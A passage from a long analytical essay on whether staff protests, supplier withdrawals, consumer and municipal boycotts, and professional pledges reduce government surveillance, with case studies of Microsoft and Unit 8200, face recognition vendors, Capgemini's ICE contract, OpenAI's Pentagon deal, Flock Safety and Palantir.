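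In WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys*, employees said that management had always at least seemed open to criticism, but that over the past year it had often responded with philosophical speeches or changed the subject. One said that people weren't really afraid to speak up against Karp but doubted it would achieve anything. Palantir forbids its staff to talk to the press and requires those who leave to sign non-disparagement agreements, which makes it harder to resign publicly. According to the website Random Chaos, a spokesperson described the company as "no monolith of belief", where fierce disagreement was normal. That may be true, but a company can allow disagreement without acting on it.

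In November 2026, Karp said that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). His staff may have influenced him, but nothing public connects the remark to their protests, and President Trump had already admitted overreach. It is also not publicly known how many people have left Palantir over its work for ICE, so nobody can say whether their departures slowed anything or left the company with fewer critics.

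Alex Bores left Palantir to seek public office and regulate AI, and later ran for Congress. According to *Palantir INSIDER Turns Against Big Tech as AI Industry SPENDS BIG* (Legal AF, 2026), the AI industry spent heavily against him. The spending suggests that companies thought he could hurt them more as a lawmaker than most employees could by complaining at work.

### Where the four views disagree

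Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts, such as whether a police force or intelligence agency that loses a supplier can soon find a substitute. It is also unclear whether boycotts can put pressure on companies that sell to governments, since most people buy nothing from a firm like Palantir.

Professional pledges could give scarce workers more power, but only if signers keep their word when someone offers them a well-paid job. The case for shame and disclosure depends on stigma leading to laws at least some of the time.

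## What happened to the surveillance after companies withdrew?

A customer that loses a supplier can go without, find another or do the work itself. Three sets of withdrawals since 2020 show which the customers chose. Microsoft cut off part of Israel's military intelligence service, three American companies stopped offering face recognition to the police, and the French IT services company Capgemini sold a subsidiary that had agreed to trace immigrants for ICE.

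### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2022. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to figures Berger cites. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reported that the system could process up to a million calls an hour.

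Microsoft's staff objected well before this became public. From 2024, No Azure for Apartheid campaigned for the company to end its contracts with Israel's defence ministry. Protesters interrupted most of the main speeches one morning at a company conference, including chief executive Satya Nadella's, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In August 2025, protesters got into the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired two of the employees involved.

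The campaign and wider criticism led Microsoft to conduct an internal review. In May 2025 the company announced that, as far as it knew, it had kept to its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian* and the Israeli magazine *+972* revealed the store of phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. It disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, on 25 September, 50 days after the report and more than a year after the staff campaign began.

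The dates suggest that the reporting had more effect than the protests. More than a year of campaigning had produced only a review that cleared Microsoft. The Guardian then supplied evidence the protesters had lacked, showing that a particular unit was using Azure in a way that broke Microsoft's terms. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper and said some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not look at customers' data in such investigations.

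Still, the staff probably contributed. The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees seem to have helped produce the report. The protests had also pushed Microsoft to defend itself in May, which made the August revelations more embarrassing, much as Polaroid's 1970 promise made the receipt published in 1977 more embarrassing. Some Microsoft shareholders argued, in a proposal the company published, that it had acted only after persistent reporting and an outcry from employees and the public.

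Unit 8200 moved its data off Microsoft's cloud within days of the Guardian's report, before Microsoft cut it off, according to Datamation. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Copying all 11,500 terabytes would take about eleven days over a dedicated line carrying 100 gigabits a second, or three and a half months over a line a tenth as fast. If the move really took days, the unit had a very fast connection, moved only some of the data, or already had the backup that Israeli officials described.

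Even with a backup of the recordings, the unit would have had to replace the AI services that Microsoft disabled by setting up other tools for searching and translating the calls and adapting them to a new system. Other cloud companies sell similar tools, so this may have taken between a few days and a few months. The best estimate is therefore no net delay for the recordings and a short delay of unknown length for the analysis. The seven weeks between the report and the cut-off helped the unit prepare, as Google's nine months' notice had helped the Pentagon with Project Maven.

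Microsoft completed the full review in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported the same findings as in September. Israel's defence ministry still bought software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, from Microsoft. Nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, as The Decoder pointed out, so the review could not establish how much surveillance had taken place or whether it had continued elsewhere.

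The review led to new rules. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and employees can now report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company is also changing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after four years in the job. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes his departure to the company's inquiries into the branch's military ties. The new rules could do more than the cut-off did if they stop a similar arrangement before it starts. But they are company policy, and Microsoft could reverse them, as Google did with its promise about weapons and surveillance.

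Berger expects intelligence agencies to rely less on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. Agencies can also require suppliers to promise not to cut them off, as Israel did in Project Nimbus. If the recordings went to Amazon under that contract, Unit 8200's new supplier has made that promise.

### Face recognition after June 2020

In 2018, employees and civil-rights groups asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and for two years it refused. Then, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, IBM announced its withdrawal from face recognition on 8 June 2020, and Amazon announced a ban on police use on 10 June. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

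The police lost little, because these companies were not their main suppliers. IBM earned little from face recognition, and Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology. Amazon did have some. The best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had used Amazon's Rekognition to compare pictures of suspects with its jail photographs, reportedly for about $7 a month. A small department that had to replace such a cheap service may well have paid more or gone without for a time.

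Most police forces that used face recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and the American firms Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, and these companies kept selling it. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a search on a DataWorks Plus system that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. The withdrawals that June would not have prevented that search.

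Clearview AI, a small New York company, was growing quickly at the time. It had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission, so officers could use it to search for people who had never been arrested. Clearview said in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. It later claimed 2,400 agencies in 2020 and 3,100 in 2021, though these totals probably include officers on free trials. ICE signed a contract with the company in August 2020. *How a top French corporation got involved in helping Trump's ICE* (Petitjean, 2026) still listed it among the agency's suppliers in February 2026.

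Much of this growth would probably have happened even if Amazon had stayed in the market. Clearview was already spreading fast before June 2020, and it supplied photographs to search, whereas Rekognition searched only those a police force already had. The three withdrawals probably caused almost no net delay for American police as a whole, and a longer interruption for a few of Amazon's customers.

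The promises by Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have lasted better than Google's, partly because they were narrow. Congress still has not passed the national law on police face recognition that Microsoft set as its condition, and in 2024 the company also barred American police from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for face recognition. Amazon's ban also appears to stand, but it covers only face matching by police in criminal investigations, so the FBI could begin a project that used Rekognition to find things such as weapons in images. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition software, but in 2023 it took a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the system would not be used for mass surveillance.

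Several governments restricted face recognition after the withdrawals. Boston banned city officials from using it in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, did the same in September and also restricted its use by private businesses. Maine passed a strict statewide law in 2021. The companies' decisions may have helped, but San Francisco had passed the first city ban in 2019, and the George Floyd protests put pressure on both lawmakers and companies. Some governments later loosened their limits. Virginia largely banned local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans also relaxed its ban that year.

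Police can get around a ban on face recognition even while it is in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had done so by asking officers elsewhere to run searches for them. A company that asks for a law may also get one that helps it sell its products. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that allowed police to use face recognition under certain safeguards.

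Clearview gave up customers only because of an existing law. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in 2020 under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face scans. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, or to state and local police in Illinois for five years. Those police forces had still been free to use Clearview after Amazon's withdrawal, but the settlement ended their access.

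### Capgemini's sale of its American unit

"Skip tracing" means finding people whose whereabouts are unknown, a service debt collectors often use. In late 2025 ICE began buying it on a large scale to find immigrants to deport. Contractors receive names and last known addresses, search commercial databases and the internet, then visit homes or workplaces to photograph them and confirm who is there. The terms allowed batches of 50,000 cases a month and bonuses for speed and accuracy, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*.

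ICE received 51 bids, according to the contract database HigherGov. The Intercept (2025) reported that the agency had hired ten contractors by late December. Capgemini Government Solutions, a subsidiary in Virginia, could have earned the most, up to $365 million over two years. Its first order was worth $4.8 million.

The French public learned of the contract on 21 January 2026 from the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that investigates large companies. Capgemini's employees were furious, and the killings of two American citizens by federal agents in Minneapolis had already turned attention to ICE. The union CGT FAPT demanded an end to the ICE contracts and also put pressure on Orange, a telephone company and Capgemini customer. A minister told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he had asked Capgemini for an explanation on the morning he found out. Capgemini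 held an emergency board meeting on 31 January and announced the next day, eleven days after the contract became public, that it would sell the subsidiary.

People disagree about what prompted the sale. Petitjean, who broke the story, considers the employees' anger decisive, while Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026) attributes the sale to pressure from the French government. The employees and the government acted within the same few days, and only after the disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said he had only recently learned of the contract. According to Capgemini, American rules on classified work prevented it from properly controlling the subsidiary. The company never explicitly linked the sale to ICE.

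Capgemini gave up very little revenue. The subsidiary brought in about €90 million, or 0.4 per cent of the group's €22.5 billion, and the first tracing order was worth roughly 0.02 per cent. Managers at the subsidiary had far more at stake. Over twelve months, it had earned $34.6 million as the lead contractor on unclassified government work, 65 per cent of it from ICE, according to Washington Technology. The full value of the tracing contract was more than ten times the $34.6 million.

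Capgemini took much longer to find a buyer for its subsidiary CGS than to decide to sell it. Capgemini (2026) announced an agreement on 12 September, and Notizie Geopolitiche's *Capgemini vende la controllata Usa che rintracciava i migranti* (2026) identified the buyer as ITC Federal, an American company that supplies technology to federal police, security and defence agencies. The price is not public. The sale was complete by 30 September, eight months after Capgemini announced that it would sell, according to ABC Bourse's *Capgemini a finalisé la cession de sa filiale CGS à ITC Federal* (2026).

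The subsidiary, now called ITC Digital Solutions, kept its developers and data scientists. *ITC Federal Acquires Capgemini Government Solutions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that ITC Federal already worked for many of the same customers, including parts of the Department of Homeland Security, and that the purchase expanded its business there. ICE therefore lost none of the people who had been working for it, and their new employer is unlikely to face questions in the French parliament.

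It is less clear whether the tracing contract itself continued. In January Capgemini's managers told staff that an appeal had prevented work on it from starting. But Petitjean found that in October 2025 the government had added tracing work worth more than $7 million to one of the subsidiary's older contracts. The $4.8 million order was due to run until 15 March, according to Verdict. The overall contract allows ICE to place new orders until December 2027, and ITC Federal presumably acquired it because Capgemini sold the subsidiary whole.

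ICE kept using contractors. In March it extended an order held by a rival contractor, SOS International, to 14 May, according to HigherGov's records. In April it was still sending contractors up to 50,000 names a month each, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 26 August it placed $57.1 million of new orders with 14 companies, each about three times the size of that company's first order, according to *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026). It is unclear from the published accounts whether the former Capgemini subsidiary was one of the 14.

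The effect on ICE was small whether or not Capgemini's subsidiary was among the 14 companies that received new orders. If each new order was three times the old one, the 14 companies' first orders totaled about $19 million. Capgemini's $4.8 million was then about a quarter of the first round if its subsidiary was among the 14, and a fifth if it was not. That is a large share for one supplier, but the new orders were worth more than twice the whole first round, though they may also cover a longer period.

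About 15 weeks passed between the end of the first orders in May and the new ones in August. Nobody has published the reason for the gap. It seems to have affected all the contractors, so Capgemini's decision probably didn't cause it, and the best estimate of the net delay from that decision is zero. Tracing was also part of a wider effort to find immigrants. *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026) describes a new national centre to handle database checks for local police, a programme to track unaccompanied children, and rapid DNA tests to check family relationships.

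### Why the customers lost so little

| | Unit 8200 | American police | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier that withdrew | Microsoft | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Capgemini |
| Time from public demand to withdrawal | More than a year from the first staff protests; 50 days from the Guardian's report | About two years for Amazon | 11 days to the decision; 8 months to complete the sale |
| What ended | Some storage and AI services | IBM's general-purpose product and police use of Amazon's; Microsoft promised not to start selling | Capgemini's ownership of the subsidiary |
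| Rival suppliers | A few large cloud companies | Several specialists | At least nine other contractors |
| Difficulty of moving | High, eased by seven weeks' warning | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Cost to the company | Part of one customer's business | Small | 0.4 per cent of revenue |
| Likely net delay | None for storage; days to months for analysis | Close to zero nationally | Zero |

The number of rival suppliers helps explain these results, but how closely the customer's work depends on a particular supplier matters just as much. ICE could give a list of names to any of its contractors and get much the same service. A police force that changed its face recognition supplier had to load its photographs into a new system and retrain its officers. Unit 8200 had built a large operation around one company's storage and software, and few other companies had room for it.

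That makes Microsoft's withdrawal the one that came closest to hurting the customer. If Microsoft had acted on the day of the Guardian's report, and the unit had no backup, the unit would have lost years of recordings at once. But a sudden cut-off could also harm people who have nothing to do with surveillance, for example if the same subscriptions supported a hospital. A company that deletes a government's data without warning may also break its contract. Suppliers therefore have good reasons to give notice, even though notice lets the customer avoid losing its data.

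Each company gave up business it could easily afford to lose, as the earlier calculation about boycotts would predict. The customer can lose much more than the supplier does. Azure mattered far more to Unit 8200 than the disabled subscriptions did to Microsoft. Campaigners have the best chance of slowing surveillance where a contract is minor for the supplier but hard for the customer to replace. Cloud storage is more likely to meet both conditions than the tracing work that 51 companies bid for.

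How a company leaves also matters. Capgemini could have closed the subsidiary, or kept it and refused further work from ICE. Closing it would have broken up a trained team and forced ICE, at least for a while, to find other suppliers for the subsidiary's 13 ICE contracts. Capgemini would also have had to pay the staff severance and forgo the sale price. Instead it sold the subsidiary, which ended its own involvement at the lowest cost and left the team in place for ICE to use.

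None of these withdrawals covered a whole market. Specialists supplied most police forces, and they could not have followed the three much richer companies that withdrew in June 2020 without giving up their main business.

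## Do customer boycotts reach companies that sell to governments?

People who object to Clearview AI or the makers of Pegasus have nothing to boycott, because those companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies. Campaigners have looked for other ways to put pressure on such companies. If a company also sells to the public, campaigners can boycott those products. If it sells to town councils, they can lobby councillors. Otherwise, they can press hospitals, pension funds and other organisations that deal with the company and have reputations to protect.

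In 2026, users quit OpenAI's chatbot over a Pentagon contract, hundreds of local governments dropped Flock Safety's cameras, and nurses marched against Palantir. The companies' responses ranged from large concessions to none.

### OpenAI's contract and the QuitGPT boycott

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, a $200 million contract to develop AI prototypes for national security. By February 2026 they were in dispute over how the military could use the technology. Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he could not "in good conscience" agree, according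 to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*.

The government, one of the world's largest buyers, retaliated with what was in effect a customer boycott. President Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and his administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

On Friday 27 February, within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon to put its models on the military's classified network.

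A campaign called QuitGPT then urged people to abandon ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Americans' removals of the app rose 295 per cent in a single day, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. Claude climbed to the top of Apple's App Store. About a week after the deal, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants.

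The figure of 2.5 million includes people who cancelled a subscription, but also people who only promised to stop using the app or shared a post about the boycott, and some of them may be counted twice. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. The rise in uninstalls doesn't show that a large share of users left either, because few people remove an app on an ordinary day. If one user in a thousand normally did so, about four in a thousand did on the day of the jump, and some may have come back.

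If OpenAI's deal was worth $200 million, like the contract Anthropic stood to lose, about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have had to cancel and stay away for a year to cost OpenAI that much revenue. That is a third of QuitGPT's total, which presumably includes many people who used the free version. OpenAI may have worried more about users moving to Claude, since that strengthened a competitor.

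OpenAI kept the contract but quickly changed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, to rework the terms, according to Axios' *Scoop*. By 2 March they had agreed on extra wording, though nobody had formally signed it. The addition barred the military from intentionally using OpenAI's models for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The original contract mentioned only "private information", which would have left the military free to use location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers. The new wording covered those too. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services.

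The added text has large exceptions. It prohibits "deliberate" tracking, which leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data while targeting someone else, and it doesn't protect most foreigners. The NSA could gain access later through what Altman called "a follow-on modification" to the contract, and a contract with the Pentagon doesn't restrict ICE or the police. The two parties could also agree to remove the added text.

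The boycott probably contributed only a little to the change. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the wording within three days, before most monthly subscriptions would have renewed and a day before QuitGPT's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters. Public criticism in general seems to have mattered more. Altman had tried to answer thousands of questions about the deal on social media, and he admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

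Altman admitted this to OpenAI's employees before he admitted it publicly, so he may have been at least as worried about losing staff as about losing users. Engineers who objected to the deal could have gone to work for Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal may have been the most important cause. It had shown the public which clauses to look for, and angry users could switch to Anthropic. QuitGPT's statement about the boycott began with that refusal. The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just lost one supplier over the same issue, and it may have given up nothing it wanted, since one of its officials told Axios that the added language showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

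The boycotters also had trouble finding an alternative to ChatGPT from a company that didn't supply the military. QuitGPT had recommended Google's Gemini, among others, but Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon at the end of April, so anyone who had moved to Gemini in March was again the customer of a military supplier. Other companies signed deals in May.

### Ring and the households that own the cameras

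Amazon's Ring sells doorbell cameras to households and helps police obtain the recordings. Officers can ask nearby owners for footage through a feature called Community Requests, and each owner decides whether to send it. In October 2025, Ring and Flock Safety announced that they would connect Flock's systems to this feature.

In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which a neighbourhood's cameras used AI to find a lost dog. According to the Associated Press' *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), viewers wondered whether the cameras could track people as easily, and many said they would turn the feature off. On 12 February Ring (2026) announced that it and Flock, a police surveillance firm, had cancelled their planned partnership, which it said would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated".

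Neither company mentioned the advertisement, and the dog-finding feature had nothing to do with Flock. But the companies had kept to the plan for four months and then dropped it within days of the outcry, so the backlash was probably at least part of the reason. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) linked the decision to the backlash and to the senator's oversight of Ring.

Ring's customers had unusual leverage because they supply the recordings as well as buy the cameras. Owners who distrusted Flock could have kept buying and using Ring doorbells and still made Ring's connection to Flock useless by ignoring every police request.

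Ring gave up very little. The connection had never gone live, so no police force lost a capability it already had, and officers can still use Community Requests. According to Police1, Ring said it would "continue with our current partners". It made no promise about face recognition, which Markey had asked Amazon to remove from the doorbells. In November, Ring announced a $250 camera that flies around the house and a $1,000 robot that patrols by itself (Gil, 2026, *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House*).

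The advertisement may have done more harm to Flock. Fortune (2026) reported that the advertisement showed only Ring's technology but made millions of people wary of Flock's network as well.

### The towns that dropped Flock

Flock's licence-plate readers record passing cars in thousands of American communities, and police in one town can search the cameras of many others. Residents cannot cancel the service themselves, but they elect the officials who can. Flock says that it has no contract giving ICE direct access to its cameras, and that it cannot stop a police department from sharing data with federal agents because its customers own the data. This gives residents a reason to concentrate on local officials.

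The campaign group Secure Justice counts the governments that leave Flock. The table's August figures come from TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), and its December figure comes from Overcash's *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (2026).

| Period | Contracts lost or gained | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 cities and counties left | Secure Justice |
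| January to late August 2026 | 165 left | Secure Justice |
| August 2026 alone | 90 left, four times as many as in July | Secure Justice |
| January to early December 2026 | Nearly 300 state and local governments left | Secure Justice |
| January to late August 2026 | About ten new city partnerships for every non-renewal | Flock |

If the counts are comparable, about 130 governments left between the end of August and the start of December, a little over 40 a month. That is less than half of August's pace but nearly twice July's.

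Flock's claim of ten gains for every loss is harder to assess, because the company did not say how many customers it had added. If it had lost 165 governments by late August, it would have needed about 1,650 new ones, a third of the 5,000 communities it says use its products. Flock may have counted only contracts that expired, while Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and contracts that governments ended early. Both figures could therefore be right, and Flock may still have been gaining more towns than it lost.

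Flock was nevertheless in trouble by the autumn. It had about 1,600 employees before October, when 18 per cent left voluntarily. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company announced it would lay off 28 per cent of those who remained, more than 350 people. Together, the departures and layoffs would cut the workforce by about 41 per cent. Flock said it was managing its costs after slower growth, according to *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026).

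The lost contracts alone do not seem to justify such large cuts. Flock said its recurring revenue had passed $500 million a year. That is $100,000 for each of its 5,000 communities, and the true average is lower because private businesses and housing associations pay some of it. Losing 300 governments would then cost Flock at most about $30 million, or 6 per cent of revenue.

But in April investors had valued Flock at $8.3 billion, about 17 times its revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to keep growing fast. A campaign that discourages new customers can hurt such a company badly even if most existing customers stay. Overcash cautions that nobody knows how much of the slowdown was due to political opposition rather than competitors or other commercial problems.

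When communities leave, the network also becomes less useful to those that remain. If 300 of 5,000 communities left and none joined, the network would lose 6 per cent of its communities but nearly 12 per cent of the pairs that could search each other's cameras.

### Whether the cameras went away

Some towns gave up the technology altogether. In August 2026, Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock cameras. The city had approved a trial of plate readers from Axon, another police supplier, but then decided not to replace Flock's cameras at all, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. The mayor acknowledged that the cameras had helped the police but thought the potential for abuse was too great. Tempe's decision took away a capability its police had been using, and few of the corporate withdrawals since 2020 did that.

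Denver only changed suppliers. Its council rejected a $666,000 extension of the Flock contract in May 2025 over privacy concerns, but less than a year later the city gave Axon a one-year, $150,000 contract. New Hanover County in North Carolina cancelled only part of a $219,000 surveillance contract, the fixed plate readers. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many governments followed Tempe and how many switched suppliers as Denver did, so the total reduction in surveillance is unknown.

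Flock's cameras sometimes stay on after a vote to cancel. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that police departments have had to unplug or remove some cameras because Flock ignored requests to take them down. In Lincoln Park, Michigan, officials covered the cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do. Secure Justice dates each departure by the vote or the news report, so it counts some departures before the cameras are gone.

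In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to pause funding for Flock's cameras. One agency had already committed at least $30 million to expanding the network, and this one order put many towns' payments in doubt. Flock limited the effect by letting some towns use their cameras for 90 days without paying, and it offered some a way out of their contracts without penalty if the funding did not return. Several communities left. In the others, the boycott reduced Flock's revenue before it reduced surveillance. In November, state lawmakers introduced a bill that could restrict license plate readers or the grants that pay for them.

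Flock also added auditing controls to its product in August to answer fears about police misuse, as Duffy reported in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (2026). Techdirt's *Cop Shops Keep On Dropping Flock Like It's Hot* (2026) argues that lost renewals, more than bad publicity, forced the company to act. The timing only loosely supports this, because the controls came before most of August's cancellations, but Flock would have known that customers were wavering. The controls may stop an officer from looking up a former partner's car, but they do not reduce the number of cars the cameras record.

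The effect on future products could be larger, because Flock has fewer people to develop anything new and is merging its drone team into a broader technology group. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* says the company will concentrate on drones, "responsible" plate readers and community safety, so it is staying in the business. Axon and other rivals could also hire the people it dismissed. Still, of the companies considered so far, Flock is the clearest case of a surveillance developer that shrank while customers were leaving over privacy.

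### Palantir's hospitals and investors

Palantir sells to government agencies and other companies, so campaigners have to work through its customers and shareholders. On 27 August 2026 the trade union National Nurses United held protests in eight American cities, its largest co-ordinated action against the company, according to *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026). The union wanted hospitals and elected officials to cut ties with Palantir. It objected to ELITE, a Palantir application that ICE agents use to locate people they may deport. Nurses also feared that hospital managers would let software decide how many nurses should work on a ward. Because staffing decisions affect their own jobs, they may stay in the campaign longer than people who act only out of sympathy for immigrants.

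In Chicago the protesters gathered outside the Cook County Pension Board, which has invested millions of dollars of nurses' pension money in Palantir. One speaker said that the Illinois pension board had tripled its investment in the company since 2025. *Purge Palantir* (2025), a campaign page from the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, provides letters to send to the heads of companies that use Palantir, a map of Palantir's clients, and guides to selling its shares and opposing its work for England's National Health Service. The page lists an August 2026 executive order by Chicago's mayor among the movement's successes.

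Selling shares is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Palantir was worth about $430 billion in November 2026, so a pension fund that sold $10 million of Palantir shares would be selling about 0.002 per cent of the company. The buyers would probably be investors who care less about the company's conduct, as happened in the campaign against apartheid.

Palantir would lose revenue if hospitals cancelled their contracts, but it has been growing too fast for any such loss to show. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3 billion, 96 per cent more than a year earlier. Revenue from the US government also rose 96 per cent, to $953 million, and revenue from American companies rose 148 per cent, to $984 million. If campaigners had persuaded those companies to cancel a tenth of their business with Palantir,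 its total revenue would still have grown by more than 85 per cent.

The same results are somewhat encouraging for the campaigners. Palantir earned more from American companies than from the US government for the first time, so it now depends more on customers that have to worry about patients, shoppers and staff. Total contract value, which indicates how much future work customers have agreed to, rose by only 6 per cent. That might mean slower growth later, though no evidence links it to the protests.

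In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion over five years, or up to $200 million a year on average. At the third quarter's rate, American companies pay Palantir about $3.9 billion a year. To offset the agreement's full value, campaigners would need a boycott that cut this revenue by about 5 per cent.

The government might retaliate if Palantir refused to work for ICE, as it did against Anthropic. Palantir's US government revenue is running at about $3.8 billion a year. If its managers thought that dropping ICE would put all of that at risk, they would hold out until campaigners had driven away nearly all its American corporate customers. There is no public sign that pressure from hospitals, investors or anyone else has persuaded Palantir to give up its immigration work.

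### Whom the pressure protects

Flock's customers were easier to persuade than the federal agencies that buy from Palantir, partly because Flock's contracts with towns are small and come up for renewal often. Residents can speak at council meetings and vote against councillors who ignore them. Plate readers also record almost everyone who drives past, including the people who elect the council, whereas Palantir's ELITE is for finding immigrants who may face deportation and cannot vote in federal elections.

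OpenAI's added wording follows the same pattern. It protects Americans, who can cancel a subscription or complain to Congress, and leaves out most people abroad. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored had no such influence over Microsoft and depended on journalists and the company's own staff to act for them.

Customers and voters can also act on behalf of other people. Some of the anger at Flock came from fear that ICE would use the company's cameras against immigrants. The towns that switched the cameras off protected every passing driver, including those who couldn't vote.

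## Do professional pledges hold?

Most people who objected to Flock's cameras or OpenAI's contract could act only as customers or voters. People with the skills to build such systems can also publicly pledge not to.

An engineer can turn down a job without telling anyone, but a public pledge shows how many people object. *Interface with the Public*, an ethics teaching text from the American Physical Society, makes this point about physicists who signed a pledge against missile-defence money in the 1980s. They could have refused the money silently, but they also wanted Congress to know how many of them objected. Publicity may also help signers keep their word. *About the pledge organizers*, on the Never Again pledge's website, neveragain.tech, argues that people are more likely to carry out a private decision once they have announced it.

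A pledge can also help people who would refuse a project alongside their colleagues but not alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness can stop such a group from acting. Suppose that one of 100 engineers will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. But if the engineer who was waiting for one person decides to wait for two, only one refuses. Organisers could prevent this by keeping the names secret until 50 people had signed, since each signer would then know that at least 49 others were taking the same risk. None of the technology pledges discussed here had such a condition.

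Some professions control who may practise, so they can, at least in principle, punish members who do forbidden work. Most pledges rely instead on the signers' consciences.

### What one more signature is worth

Someone asked to sign a pledge that already has thousands of names may doubt that one more will matter. Suppose a company will drop a surveillance contract once a certain number of people have signed, but nobody outside knows the number. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5,000, one more signature has a 1 in 5,000 chance of tipping the decision. The expected gain is

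*G = D/N*

where *D* is the delay the decision would win and *N* is 5,000. If losing the contract would delay by six months a system for tracking a million people, *D* is 500,000 person-years, and one signature gains 100 person-years on average. An engineer who runs the risk described earlier, an expected loss of $20,000 in pay, would be giving up $200 for each year that one person goes untracked. The signature will almost certainly change nothing, but the small chance that it does is worth a good deal.

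The calculation assumes that the company would yield if enough people signed. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that some number up to 5,000 would be enough, the expected gain falls to 10 person-years. If the customer can replace the company at once, *D* is zero and so is the expected gain, however many people sign. ICE was roughly in that position when Capgemini sold its subsidiary.

The assumption of equal likelihood may also be unreasonable given what a signer knows. If a company has already ignored a petition with 3,000 names, the 300th signature on a petition that will end with about 300 has almost no chance of changing its decision. Some signatures also matter more than others. Managers have more reason to worry about ten engineers they are trying to hire than about a thousand people who would never have applied. An early or well-known signer may bring in others, which makes that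 signature worth more than the formula suggests.

### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Two years later the programme began recruiting university scientists and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund at Cornell University responded with a petition, which organisers later combined with one from the University of Illinois. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text kept by the American Physical Society.

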